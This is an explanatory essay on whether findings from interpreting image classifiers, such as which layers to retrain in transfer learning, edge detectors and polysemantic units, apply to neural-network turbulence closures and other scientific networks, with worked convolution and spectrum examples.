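# Whether lessons from interpreting image classifiers carry over to neural networks used in science

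## What is the claim, and what does it compare?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that it learns from examples. Much of what researchers believe about the inside of trained networks comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In 2023 Adam Subel, who had just led a study of networks that model turbulence, said that some of those beliefs fail for scientific networks, which learn from measured or simulated data to predict quantities such as wind or temperature. He said in Rice University's press release about the study, *Scientific AI’s ‘black box’ is no match for 200-year-old method*, that some conclusions in the machine-learning literature do "not apply to many critical applications in science and engineering".

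The release also has a softer version, in which its writer says that lessons from work such as classifying static images may not apply to scientific machine learning. Subel's quoted sentence has no "may" and names commercial and medical applications instead of static images. The literature behind both versions is mostly the same, though. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023) tested a received rule about which layers of a network to retrain for a new task. For that rule they cited one paper on image classification and another on detecting abnormalities in brain scans, which is also image classification. The rule failed in their turbulence networks, but they drew a narrower conclusion in the paper than in the release, writing that some or all of the findings are probably specific to the three pairs of simulated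 flows, the one network design and the one application they studied.

Pedram Hassanzadeh, the study's corresponding author, also said that the common methods for understanding networks "have not shown much success for natural and engineering system applications", at least not in a way that let anyone connect the results to the physics. Without that qualification, the remark would be too strong. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding how a model computes its output, and "explainability" for connecting that understanding to what scientists already know about the subject. They consider interpretability without explainability fairly common and give convolutional networks as an example. Researchers can inspect what the layers contain, but such inspections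 "often remain qualitative and visual in nature". Hassanzadeh's complaint is mainly about explainability. A tool can highlight one corner of a wind map without showing what physical process is at work there.

### How a convolutional network computes

The networks in the 2023 study are convolutional, like the image classifiers behind the received view. Such a network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which slides small grids of weights (kernels) over the previous layer's output. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and writes the sum into the matching cell of its own output (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

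In a 5 by 5 image whose rows all read 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right. A 3 by 3 kernel whose rows all read −1, 0, 1 can detect this boundary. At the far left, the kernel covers 2, 2, 2 in each of three rows. Each row contributes −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers 2, 2, 7, and each row contributes 5, so the sum is 15. The last position covers 2, 7, 7 and also gives 15. The same happens at all three heights, so the output is a 3 by 3 grid whose rows read 0, 15, 15. People call this kernel an edge detector because it gives zero where the image is uniform and a large number beside the boundary. A kernel whose nine weights are all 1/9 instead gives rows of 2, 3.67, 5.33, which smooths the sharp step into a gradual increase.

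The grid shrank from 5 cells to 3 because a kernel *k* cells wide fits into an input *i* cells wide in only (*i* − *k*) + 1 positions. Designers often pad the border with extra cells to keep the size constant.

A layer usually handles several grids at once, its channels. A colour photograph enters a network as three channels (red, green and blue). In the notation of Subel and colleagues, a layer computes

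$$g_\ell^{\,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_\beta W_\ell^{\beta,j} \circledast g_{\ell-1}^{\,\beta} + b_\ell^{\,j}\Big)$$

Here $g_\ell^{\,j}$ is the output of channel *j* in layer ℓ, which researchers call an activation. The layer slides the kernel $W_\ell^{\beta,j}$ over channel β of the previous layer, sums the results over all β, and adds a constant $b_\ell^{\,j}$, the bias. The function σ then replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, adding a bias of −5 turns the row 0, 15, 15 into −5, 10, 10, and σ turns that into 0, 10, 10. Without σ, the stack of layers would reduce to a single linear operation, and extra layers would add nothing.

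The turbulence network has eleven such layers. Most have 64 input channels and 64 output channels, with a separate 5 by 5 kernel for each pair, or 4,096 kernels per layer. In total, the network has about 37,000 kernels and 930,000 weights, which the press release rounds to 40,000 and a million. Each layer lets information travel two cells further in every direction, so after eleven layers every output cell depends on a 45 by 45 patch of the input. Layers near the input are called "shallow" and layers near the output "deep". People want tools for interpreting the network because nobody can tell what 930,000 weights do by reading them.

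### Labels, fields and the missing term

An image classifier reduces a whole picture to one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. The turbulence network does regression, meaning it predicts quantities instead of a category. It takes in two maps of a flow, one of the vorticity (how fast the fluid spins at each point) and one of the stream function (whose contour lines trace the flow), and returns a third map of the same size, 128 by 128, or 16,384 numbers. Training minimises the average squared error over that map. Unlike a label, the map can be partly right, for example about the big swirls but not the small ones. The two kinds of network thus differ in inputs, targets and structure at once.

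Rice University described the network as predicting how flows change over time, which is a little loose. A conventional equation solver steps the flow forward in time, and the network supplies one term that the solver cannot compute.

The term is missing because a simulation divides space into cells and stores one value per cell. Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024), in *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*, put the typical spacing in the atmosphere at 100 to 200 kilometres for climate models from the late 2010s. They put the practical limit at around 10 kilometres, since finer grids would leave no computing budget for the many repeated runs that calibration requires. Convective clouds range from centimetres to hundreds of kilometres, according to *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024). The smallest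 eddies in the air measure millimetres.

One might hope that the small motions average out. They don't, because the equations of fluid flow multiply velocities together, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose the wind in one half of a cell blows at 1 metre per second and in the other half at 3. The stored average is 2, and its square is 4. But the average of the two squares, 1 and 9, is 5. The solver is short by 1. Had the wind been 2 throughout, the stored average would be the same and the solver would be short by nothing. Bracco and colleagues write the general case as

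$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}}{\partial t} = F(\bar{x}) + \underbrace{\overline{F(x)} - F(\bar{x})}_{\Pi}$$

where *x* is the state of the flow, *F* the law that governs it, and the bar means averaging over cells. The solver knows $F(\bar{x})$. It does not know Π, the effect of everything smaller than a cell. A subgrid closure is a formula or a network that estimates Π from the averaged flow alone. One cell's average cannot settle the matter, as the wind example shows, so a closure has to draw on something more, such as the pattern in the surrounding cells.

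More than a century of work has produced no general way to derive closures from first principles. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, call the defects of existing closures the main source of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from missing knowledge, not chance) in climate projections and weather forecasts. Clouds are a notorious case. *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes them as the factor that makes it hard to tell how hot the planet will get.

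Subel and colleagues generated training examples by running simulations fine enough to need no closure, on grids of up to 2,048 by 2,048 points, then averaging the results down to 128 by 128 and computing Π exactly from the difference. They trained one network on 2,000 of these snapshots. Compared with the finest simulations, the coarse grid has 256 times fewer points and takes time steps ten times as long, and this saving in computation is the reason to use a closure.

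An offline test compares the closure's Π with stored data. An online test runs the closure inside the coarse simulation, where its errors affect its own later inputs. The two tests can disagree badly. Jakhar and colleagues describe an older closure, derived by cutting off a mathematical series after its leading term. Its maps of Π have a correlation above 0.9 with the true maps, but it makes simulations become unstable.

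### Moving a network to a new setting

Closures that learn from data extrapolate poorly, which matters a great deal for climate. A network trained on today's atmosphere may fail in a warmer one because the new data differ from its training data, a difference called a distribution shift. Transfer learning is one remedy. Subel and colleagues start with a network trained on a base system, for which data are plentiful. They copy its weights, freeze most of them, and continue training the rest on a small dataset from the new system, called the target. With 200 snapshots from the target, the retrained network did as well there as the original network, trained on 2,000 snapshots, did on the base system. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a climate example from Sun and colleagues. A network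 that replaced a model's treatment of atmospheric gravity waves lost accuracy when carbon dioxide quadrupled, then improved markedly after retraining with about 1% of the data from the warmer climate.

An eleven-layer network offers 2,047 possible combinations of layers to unfreeze, and testing each one properly would require separate retraining and separate offline and online tests. People therefore rely on a rule of thumb from work on images, which is to keep the shallow layers and retrain the deep ones. The reasoning is that shallow layers learn properties that nearly all images share, while deep layers learn properties particular to the training set. Earlier studies that used transfer learning for turbulence and weather mostly followed this rule or retrained nearly every layer. In the 2023 networks, retraining the shallow layers worked better.

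### Spectra

Hassanzadeh's group looked for the reason with Fourier analysis, a method from the 1820s that rewrites data as a sum of waves. The release gives the example of a thermometer read every minute for a year, which produces 525,600 numbers. Fourier analysis turns them into another 525,600 numbers, each of which measures the strength of one rhythm. Most are close to zero. The 24-hour rhythm has a tall spike because temperatures rise by day and fall by night. This daily cycle was also in the original readings, but it was hard to see there.

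A map of a flow can likewise be written as a sum of ripples, some stretching across the whole map and others repeating every few cells. A ripple's wavenumber is the number of times it repeats across the map, so a low wavenumber means a large scale. The spectrum is the amount of the map's variation at each wavenumber. On a grid 128 cells wide, the finest ripple repeats every two cells, so its wavenumber is 64.

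Kernels also have spectra, which makes the approach useful for looking inside a network. By a standard theorem, sliding a kernel over a map has the same effect as multiplying the strength of each ripple by some factor, so we can describe any kernel by the scales it lets through. The averaging kernel from the worked example leaves the uniform part of a map unchanged and removes a left-to-right ripple that repeats every three cells, so it is a crude low-pass filter, one that keeps large scales. The edge detector gives nothing for the uniform part and responds most strongly to a ripple that repeats every four cells, so it is a band-pass filter, one that picks out a middle range. Turbulence physicists already think in terms of scales, so they can interpret a kernel's spectrum more easily than its nine weights.

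### Three readings of "carry over"

Subel spoke of conclusions and Hassanzadeh of tools, and either claim could be true without the other. People often make a broader claim alongside them about how networks organise what they learn.

A specific finding carries over if the same experiment, run on a scientific network, gives the same answer. One such finding is the rule "retrain the deep layers." A single clear failure shows that the rule doesn't hold everywhere, but it shows little about how often the rule fails, and three pairs of two-dimensional flows are a small sample of science. It also doesn't show why the rule failed. A turbulence network differs from an image classifier in many ways, and any of them could explain a different answer. So could the kind of shift between base and target, which isn't specific to physics.

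A method carries over if it still gives trustworthy answers, even if they differ from the answers it gives for image classifiers. Subel and colleagues used the loss landscape, a technique from general machine-learning research that maps how a network's error changes with small changes to its weights. It worked on turbulence and, like the retraining tests, favoured the shallow layers. It therefore helped explain why a finding about image classifiers had not carried over. Judging a method is harder than checking a finding, because most tools produce some output whether or not it is right. A heat map, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, always highlights something. The evidence has to come from cases where the correct answer is known independently, from physics or because someone built it into the test.

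The general picture behind the rule of thumb is that shallow layers hold simple, widely useful properties, deep layers hold specialised ones, and people can recognise and name at least some of the parts. No single experiment tests this picture. It could be true even if the retraining rule fails, because the rule also assumes that the new setting differs from the old one in its specialised properties and not in its basic ones. An unreadable scientific network doesn't refute the picture either. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) contrasts image networks, whose first layers often contain edge detectors, with a network that was fitted to the binding energies of atomic nuclei and has layers with little or no meaning in nuclear physics. But the image network is convolutional and the nuclear one is a plain feedforward network, so either the design or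 the subject could account for the difference.

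## What have researchers learned by looking inside image classifiers?

The rule that failed in the turbulence networks, and much of the thinking behind it, comes from a handful of experiments from 2013 to 2017. Nearly all of them used networks modelled on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition used about 1.3 million of them, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "tabby cat" or "espresso". These networks are now outdated, and newer work on much larger ones has confirmed some of the early findings and revised others.

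### Edges first, dog faces later

Researchers can inspect a network's first-layer kernels by printing them as small pictures, because those kernels act directly on pixels. Kernels in layer 4 act on the output of layer 3, so printing them shows very little. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead picked one activation in a deep layer, set everything else in that layer to zero, and approximately undid the network's operations layer by layer, back to pixels. The result resembles a piece of the original photograph in which whatever triggered the activation stands out. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined.

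Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 channels to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, and only the backward pass showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. The shallow layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the deep ones needed 40 to 50.

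Looking inside a classifier has also helped researchers make it more accurate. Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's first-layer kernels covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. They shrank the kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four. The error rate (how often the true label was missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

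They then tested the network on other photo collections, keeping layers 1 to 7 fixed and training only a new final layer to score the labels. On Caltech-256, with 60 training photographs per category, this gave 74.2% accuracy, against 55.2% for the best earlier method. On the smaller Caltech-101, a network trained from scratch reached 46.5%, and the one with reused layers reached 86.5%. The results were weaker on a collection of full scenes with several objects. When they trained the classifier on the output of a single layer, deep layers gave much better accuracy on Caltech-256 than shallow ones. So by 2013, deep features were already useful well beyond the dataset they were learned from, at least for similar photographs.

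Zeiler and Fergus also made an early kind of heat map by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording, for each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and the network's best guess became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. They concluded that the classifier locates the object and doesn't just rely on its surroundings, but they showed this with only three photographs, which is weak evidence for a general claim. In one of the three, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to text on a car, while the label depended mostly on the wheel, so a channel can respond to something other than what drives the output.

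### Copying layers into a network for another task

A picture of what excites a channel doesn't show whether a network for another task could use that channel. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured this directly in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They called a layer's features general to the extent that a network for another task can use them, and specific otherwise.

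1. They split the 1,000 ImageNet labels at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each group.
2. They copied the first *n* layers of the A network and froze them, filled the remaining layers with random numbers, and trained those on B. They did this for every *n* from 1 to 7.
3. As a control, they copied the first *n* layers of the B network and again trained the rest on B. The task stays the same here, so any loss comes from cutting the network in two and freezing one part.
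4. They repeated both versions with the copied layers free to go on learning, which people call fine-tuning.

A network trained on B in the ordinary way labelled 62.5% of test photographs correctly. The networks with frozen layers compared with this baseline as follows.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B (control) | Copied from A | Main cause of the loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None to explain |
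| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Cutting the network |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Cutting the network |
| 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Clear loss | Features specific to A |

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the surprising losses in the control to "fragile co-adaptation", in which neighbouring layers come to depend on each other in ways that training the upper layers alone does not recover. Most of the loss in the middle of the network is therefore not evidence of specialisation. The loss is mainly due to features that suit the old labels but not the new ones only in layers 6 and 7.

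The similarity of the tasks also mattered. Yosinski and colleagues made a second split between 551 labels for man-made things and 449 for natural things. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features learned on the dissimilar task still beat random ones. With three or more layers of random weights, the networks did little better than guessing.

The advice to retrain only the last layers is based on the generality of shallow layers and on the risk of overfitting, since a network that retrains many weights on few examples tends to fit chance features of those examples. Yosinski and colleagues described the usual practice as freezing the copied layers when data are scarce and the layers hold many weights, and fine-tuning them otherwise. Zeiler and Fergus had in effect already followed this practice on the Caltech photographs.

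But the evidence for the rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. The 2014 experiment always kept the shallow layers and replaced the deep ones, so it didn't test the reverse. Its target dataset was large, whereas people use the rule when data are scarce. Its best networks kept training every layer, including the copied ones. They beat ordinary training on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. (Networks copied from B and fine-tuned on B showed no such gain, so longer training can't explain it.) Finally, A and B differed in their labels and in the objects shown, but both consisted of ordinary photographs. A turbulence network moved to a new flow still predicts the same quantity, but from a different kind of input.

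### Larger networks specialise less

A decade later, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, repeated the split between man-made and natural things on newer networks. ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 50 layers, kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 of its convolutional layers copied and frozen. Smaller versions with 18 and 34 layers lost almost as much accuracy as the 2014 network had. They found less specialisation in the deeper, more accurate networks, where one would expect more if specialisation with depth were inherent to convolutional networks.

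Babaiee and colleagues' most striking result was that transfer did not lower accuracy at any depth in a design called ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt splits each convolution into two steps. One slides a single kernel over each channel separately, and the other combines the channels at each position without using neighbouring cells. The researchers froze only the sliding kernels and trained the combining weights afresh, so they showed that the spatial patterns are reusable, but not that whole layers are. The patterns do seem remarkably interchangeable. Shuffling the kernels among the layers lowered accuracy only from 86.9% to 86.2%, and reusing the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network did not lower it at all. When the researchers instead copied the combining weights in a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy fell even if the weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. This drop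 again looks like the co-adaptation problem, so it doesn't show whether the combining weights are specialised.

Babaiee and colleagues also ran the missing reverse experiment on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output end and training the earlier ones. They write that, by the 2014 reasoning, the result would mean the deep layers are general and the shallow ones specialized, and they take this as a reason to doubt that reasoning. But accuracy after freezing also reflects lost co-adaptation, so the reverse result doesn't settle which layers are specialized either.

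### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

The most repeatable finding is that the first layer of a network trained on photographs nearly always develops colour blobs and Gabor filters, which are kernels that respond to stripes of one width running in one direction. This happens across different datasets, and also when the network learns without labels. By 2014 it was so routine that, according to Yosinski and colleagues, any other result made people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

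Separately trained networks agree less in their deeper layers than in their first. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The researchers matched each channel in one network to the channel in another whose activations correlated with it most closely. In layer 1, 17% of channels had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in layer 2, 63% in layer 3 and 92% in layer 4, then fell to 75% in layer 5. Some channels without a close match corresponded to a small group of channels instead. On average, fewer than five channels of one network could predict a first-layer channel of the other reasonably well. From layer 3 on, such predictions worked poorly, for reasons that Li and colleagues did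 not fully understand.

In the largest recent check, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared dozens of vision models. Agreement between models was strongest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. The same held for networks trained without labels and for vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them. Part of the agreement in early layers doesn't come from training, since the first layers of even untrained networks resemble each other. Training raised the average agreement by about 145% in the shallow half of the convolutional networks and about 494% in the deep half.

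When Kapoor and colleagues showed the networks 17 sets of unusual images, the shallow layers agreed about as well as before, but the deep layers agreed less. They infer that fine-tuning only the later layers could plausibly handle such shifts. They did not test this, so the old rule still rests partly on inference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise cites studies in which fine-tuning mainly altered the top layers, though this varied across tasks. But the layers that change most when all the weights are free to change aren't necessarily the ones where retraining helps most.

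One explanation for why networks converge is the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard task has few good solutions, so networks that solve it must resemble each other. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement arises during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaks, and they credit the inputs and the network design instead. They concede that their similarity scores may miss changes later in training. The dispute matters for science because, if the inputs are the main cause, networks trained on flows could agree with one another and still share little with networks trained on photographs.

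The strongest claim of universality comes from *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025), which reports that ConvNeXt-type networks converge on eight filters and that most of their thousands of trained kernels are rescaled and shifted copies of these. This evidence also comes from image networks.

### Units with one meaning, and units with several

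Pictures of channels that respond to dog faces may be cherry-picked. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports how many channels people could interpret in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each channel, raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether a given phrase fitted most of them. They accepted a human-written description for 59% of channels in layer 1, 49% in layer 2, 64% in layer 3, 67% in layer 4 and 76% in layer 5. Even in layer 5, about a quarter of the channels had no agreed description. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while parts, objects and scenes become more frequent in layers 4 and 5. Zeiler and Fergus saw the same order.

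Researchers at OpenAI went further in *Zoom In* (2020) and looked for readable algorithms in the weights that connect units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the terms that grew out of this work. A feature is an interpretable property that the network encodes, formally a direction in its activation space. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that link them, such as curve detectors feeding units that respond to more complex shapes. The curve detectors are probably the best-studied case. In the classifier InceptionV1, each detector responds to curves of one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The experiments in *Curve Detectors*, some with synthetic images, found no meaningful second function for them.

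Many units in image classifiers respond to more than one kind of thing. By 2015, researchers had noticed units that respond to both wheels and faces. Such units are usually called polysemantic, and the usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a channel for which the image patches that activate it most strongly split about 54 to 44 between two visually distinct groups, while another channel in the same layer responds consistently to dog faces. Most of the mixed channels there split into two or three groups. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a vision transformer in which one unit separates into as many as seven groups.

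How many meanings a unit has depends partly on how the categories are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. The standard evidence for what a unit means is also unreliable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that if one collects the images that activate a feature above some threshold, many of them only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can change what the feature seems to mean. Generating an image that maximises the activation avoids these borderline cases, but the result may not resemble anything in nature.

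Because single units are unreliable, recent work mostly interprets features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the most thorough study of this kind in vision. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand, across all layers of three transformers. In blind ratings, both they and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than raw units at every depth. As in earlier work, the features progressed from colours and lines to objects, and included curve detectors that together cover all angles. Middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. Some features, such as those that mark a position in the picture, had no counterpart in the earlier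 work.

### Four lessons to test

Each of these findings leads to a prediction that one can check on a scientific network.

1. With little new data, it is best to keep the shallow layers and retrain the deep ones. Checking this takes a direct comparison, on the same new data, of networks that differ only in which layers were free to change.
2. Kernels near the input turn into detectors of edges and stripes. If a well-trained scientific network has something else there, bad settings are no longer the obvious explanation.
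3. A heat map points at the object that the label names. A wind map has no Pomeranian in it, so physics has to supply the target.
4. Some internal features match concepts that people already use, with simple ones in shallow layers and complex ones in deep layers. In a network trained on weather or flows, that would mean finding features for things like eddies or fronts that nobody had labelled in the training data.

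## How do scientific networks differ in their inputs, targets and structure?

Subel and colleagues give their reason for doubting the image-based rule in half a sentence. The usual wisdom comes from classifying static images, they write, which "often do not have a broad continuous spectrum of spatial scales". Together with what they write elsewhere about their networks, this makes an argument with four premises:

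- **Inputs.** Scientific networks take in physical fields, which have units, obey equations and vary over a broad range of scales. Photographs lack these properties.
- **Targets.** Scientific networks predict a number at every grid point, while a classifier predicts one label.
- **Structure.** Scientific networks lack the layers that classifiers use to boil a picture down to a label.
- **Dependence.** The lessons from classifiers hold only because of the inputs, targets or structure of classifiers.

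A difference between scientific networks and image classifiers matters only if some lesson relied on the two being alike in that respect. Flow maps have no colour, for example, but nobody thinks this affects which layers to retrain.

### Do photographs lack a broad range of scales?

The claim about scales is the weakest part of the argument. Subel and colleagues cite three works alongside it, but these are about transfer learning, not the statistics of photographs, which vision researchers have measured since the 1980s.

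Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of the English and Greek countryside, with no buildings or roads in them. He rewrote each as a sum of ripples and found that their amplitude fell roughly as 1/*f*, where *f* is the wavenumber. The power, which is the amplitude squared, therefore fell as 1/*f*². Ripples of one wavenumber can run in any direction, so on a two-dimensional map they fill a ring of circumference 2π*f*. The total variation between two wavenumbers is then

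$$\int_{f_1}^{f_2} \frac{c}{f^2}\, 2\pi f \, df = 2\pi c \,\ln\frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

where *c* is a constant. Only the ratio of the two wavenumbers matters. Ripples with wavenumbers from 2 to 4 hold as much variation as those from 4 to 8 or from 32 to 64, so no scale dominates. It is hard to think of a broader or more continuous spectrum.

Field warned that his sample was small and possibly biased, and that a field of grass or the night sky would probably not fit. But later measurements agree with his. Ruderman and Bialek took 70 photographs in a New Jersey wood for *Statistics of Natural Images* and found a power law with an exponent of 1.81 over a roughly 300-fold range of scales. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to 2 for patches of 128 by 128 pixels, the same size as the turbulence maps. Photographs used to train classifiers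 have similar exponents. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) reports 2.05 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and 2.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs.

The turbulence maps cover wavenumbers 1 to 64, which is less than two decades. A photograph 256 pixels wide, like those used by Field and by Ruderman and Bialek, reaches wavenumber 128, so by this measure it can contain a wider range of scales than the flow maps.

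Researchers disagree about why correlations between pixels in photographs follow a power law. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe Ruderman's model, in which someone drops cardboard shapes of random size and shade on the ground, the later ones partly covering the earlier ones. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the correlations between pixels. Apparent size depends on distance as well as real size, so the objects in a wood can easily have a wide range of apparent sizes. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) finds that covering is neither necessary nor sufficient for the power law. Mammograms, for example, have power-law spectra even though X-rays pass through tissue, so nothing in the image hides what is behind it.

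### How close are photographs to flows?

Spectral slopes from vision and turbulence research need converting before they can be compared, because vision researchers usually average the power around each ring of constant frequency *f*, while turbulence researchers usually add it up. The ring's circumference grows with *f*, so adding up makes the slope shallower by one. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives amplitude slopes of 0.8 to 1.5 for natural scenes, with a peak at 1.2. Squaring the amplitudes to get power doubles the slopes to between 1.6 and 3.0, and adding up around the ring lowers them to between 0.6 and 2.0. *Turbulent scaling law in Ogata Kōrin's Red and White Plum Blossoms* (2025), which examines whether a Japanese painting of a stream follows the statistics of turbulence, gives the same range.

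The range includes 5/3, the slope that theory predicts for a substance stirred by turbulence, such as a dye. For vorticity at scales smaller than the stirring, the classical theory of two-dimensional turbulence predicts a slope of 1, the same as in Field's average photograph, though simulations often produce steeper slopes. The study of the painting rightly concludes that a matching slope doesn't establish a connection. A spectrum shows how strong each ripple is but not how the ripples line up, and their alignment creates edges and vortices.

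Turiel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *The self-similarity properties of natural images resemble those of turbulent flows*, went beyond the spectrum and measured how sharply brightness changes along segments 8 to 64 pixels long in 45 of the woodland photographs. They compared this quantity with energy dissipation in turbulence, the rate at which friction turns motion into heat, which is greatest where the velocity changes abruptly. For both quantities, the averages of higher powers change with scale in a fixed relation to the average of the square. With one fitted constant, a formula that She and Leveque had devised for turbulence reproduced all these relations in the photographs. Turiel and colleagues proposed using photographs to test models of turbulence. The evidence comes from one wood and one kind of statistic, but it contradicts the idea that photographs lack the multi-scale character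 of flows.

### What survives of the premise about inputs

Two other differences between photographs and flows hold up better. The first is that equations relate a scientific network's inputs to each other. The turbulence network takes in the vorticity ω and the stream function ψ, which satisfy ∇²ψ = −ω. For a ripple of wavenumber *k*, the amplitude of ψ is that of ω divided by *k*². Relative to vorticity, the stream function is therefore 4,096 times weaker at wavenumber 64 than at wavenumber 1. It is a heavily smoothed copy of the vorticity and adds no information, although it may save the network some computation. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph resemble each other, but no law determines the blue channel from the red.

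The other difference is in what changes between datasets. Ruderman was struck that researchers found the same scaling in sets of photographs that each came from a different environment. In a flow, the spectrum depends on how the fluid is driven and how viscous it is. In one of the cases that Subel and colleagues studied, the forcing acts at wavenumber 25 in the base system and at wavenumber 4 in the target. The retraining rule assumes that only specialised properties change, which is therefore much safer for photographs, where the objects change but the spectrum stays familiar, than for flows, where the spectrum itself may change.

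Some theory supports treating a changed spectrum as important. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* analyses models that learn linear differential equations. Whether a model works on new data depends critically on the function space of the training data (roughly, how smooth or rough its functions are), as well as on the amount of data and the fineness of the grid. Different classes of model can respond in opposite ways, so a single rule for all scientific networks is unlikely.

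Photographs also contain objects, which Batterman and Woodward describe as smooth regions with abrupt borders, repeated at every scale. They argue that classifiers succeed by exploiting this structure, and that networks of the same design may fail on data without it. Correlations between pairs of pixels, which carry the same information as the spectrum, can help show whether two pixels belong to one object, but telling dogs from cats requires correlations among larger groups of pixels. Two kinds of data could therefore share a spectrum and still differ in the structure that a classifier uses.

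Field's own experiment shows how much the best filters depend on the data. He coded his photographs with banks of Gabor-like filters and tested which filter width packed the most variation into the fewest active filters. Widths of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves did best for most of the photographs (an octave is a doubling of wavenumber). The broadest filters did best for an artificial picture of scattered dots, and the narrowest for a sum of ten pure waves. Whether stripe detectors suit flows therefore depends on the statistics of flows, and a similar spectrum only partly settles the question.

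### What a classifier can discard

The targets do differ, and the effects of that difference are easier to work out. A classifier's label stays the same when a dog moves ten pixels to the left, whereas a closure's whole output has to move with a vortex that shifts ten cells to the left.

Amplitude matters in a similar way. Doubling the brightness of a photograph of a Pomeranian doesn't change the breed, so a classifier can sensibly learn to ignore overall strength. In the earlier example of a grid cell with winds of 1 and 3 metres per second, the solver was short by 1. If both winds double, to 2 and 6, the average is 4 and its square is 16, while the average of the squares is 20, so the solver is now short by 4. A network that had learned to ignore overall strength would miss this fourfold increase and be badly wrong.

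Batterman and Woodward report that when Ruderman turned every pixel of his woodland photographs either black or white, the deviation of the spectrum's exponent from 2 rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. People can usually still recognise the objects in such a picture. But doing the same to a flow map would make it useless as an input to a closure, because it would erase the size of every velocity difference.

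A classifier can also do without fine detail and extreme values. A blurred dog is usually still recognisable, and a glint in its eye doesn't change the label. But a closure's errors at small scales feed back into the simulation. When Subel and colleagues ran a closure trained on the wrong flow, the error in the simulated energy was most noticeable at wavenumbers above 10. Extreme values matter too because, as Turiel and colleagues point out, abrupt changes in velocity contribute most to energy dissipation.

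A classifier also has a margin for error. Batterman and Woodward note that few photographs lie near the border between cat and dog. If the score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the answer is usually the same. By contrast, if a closure is 20% too low, the simulation uses that wrong value to compute its next step.

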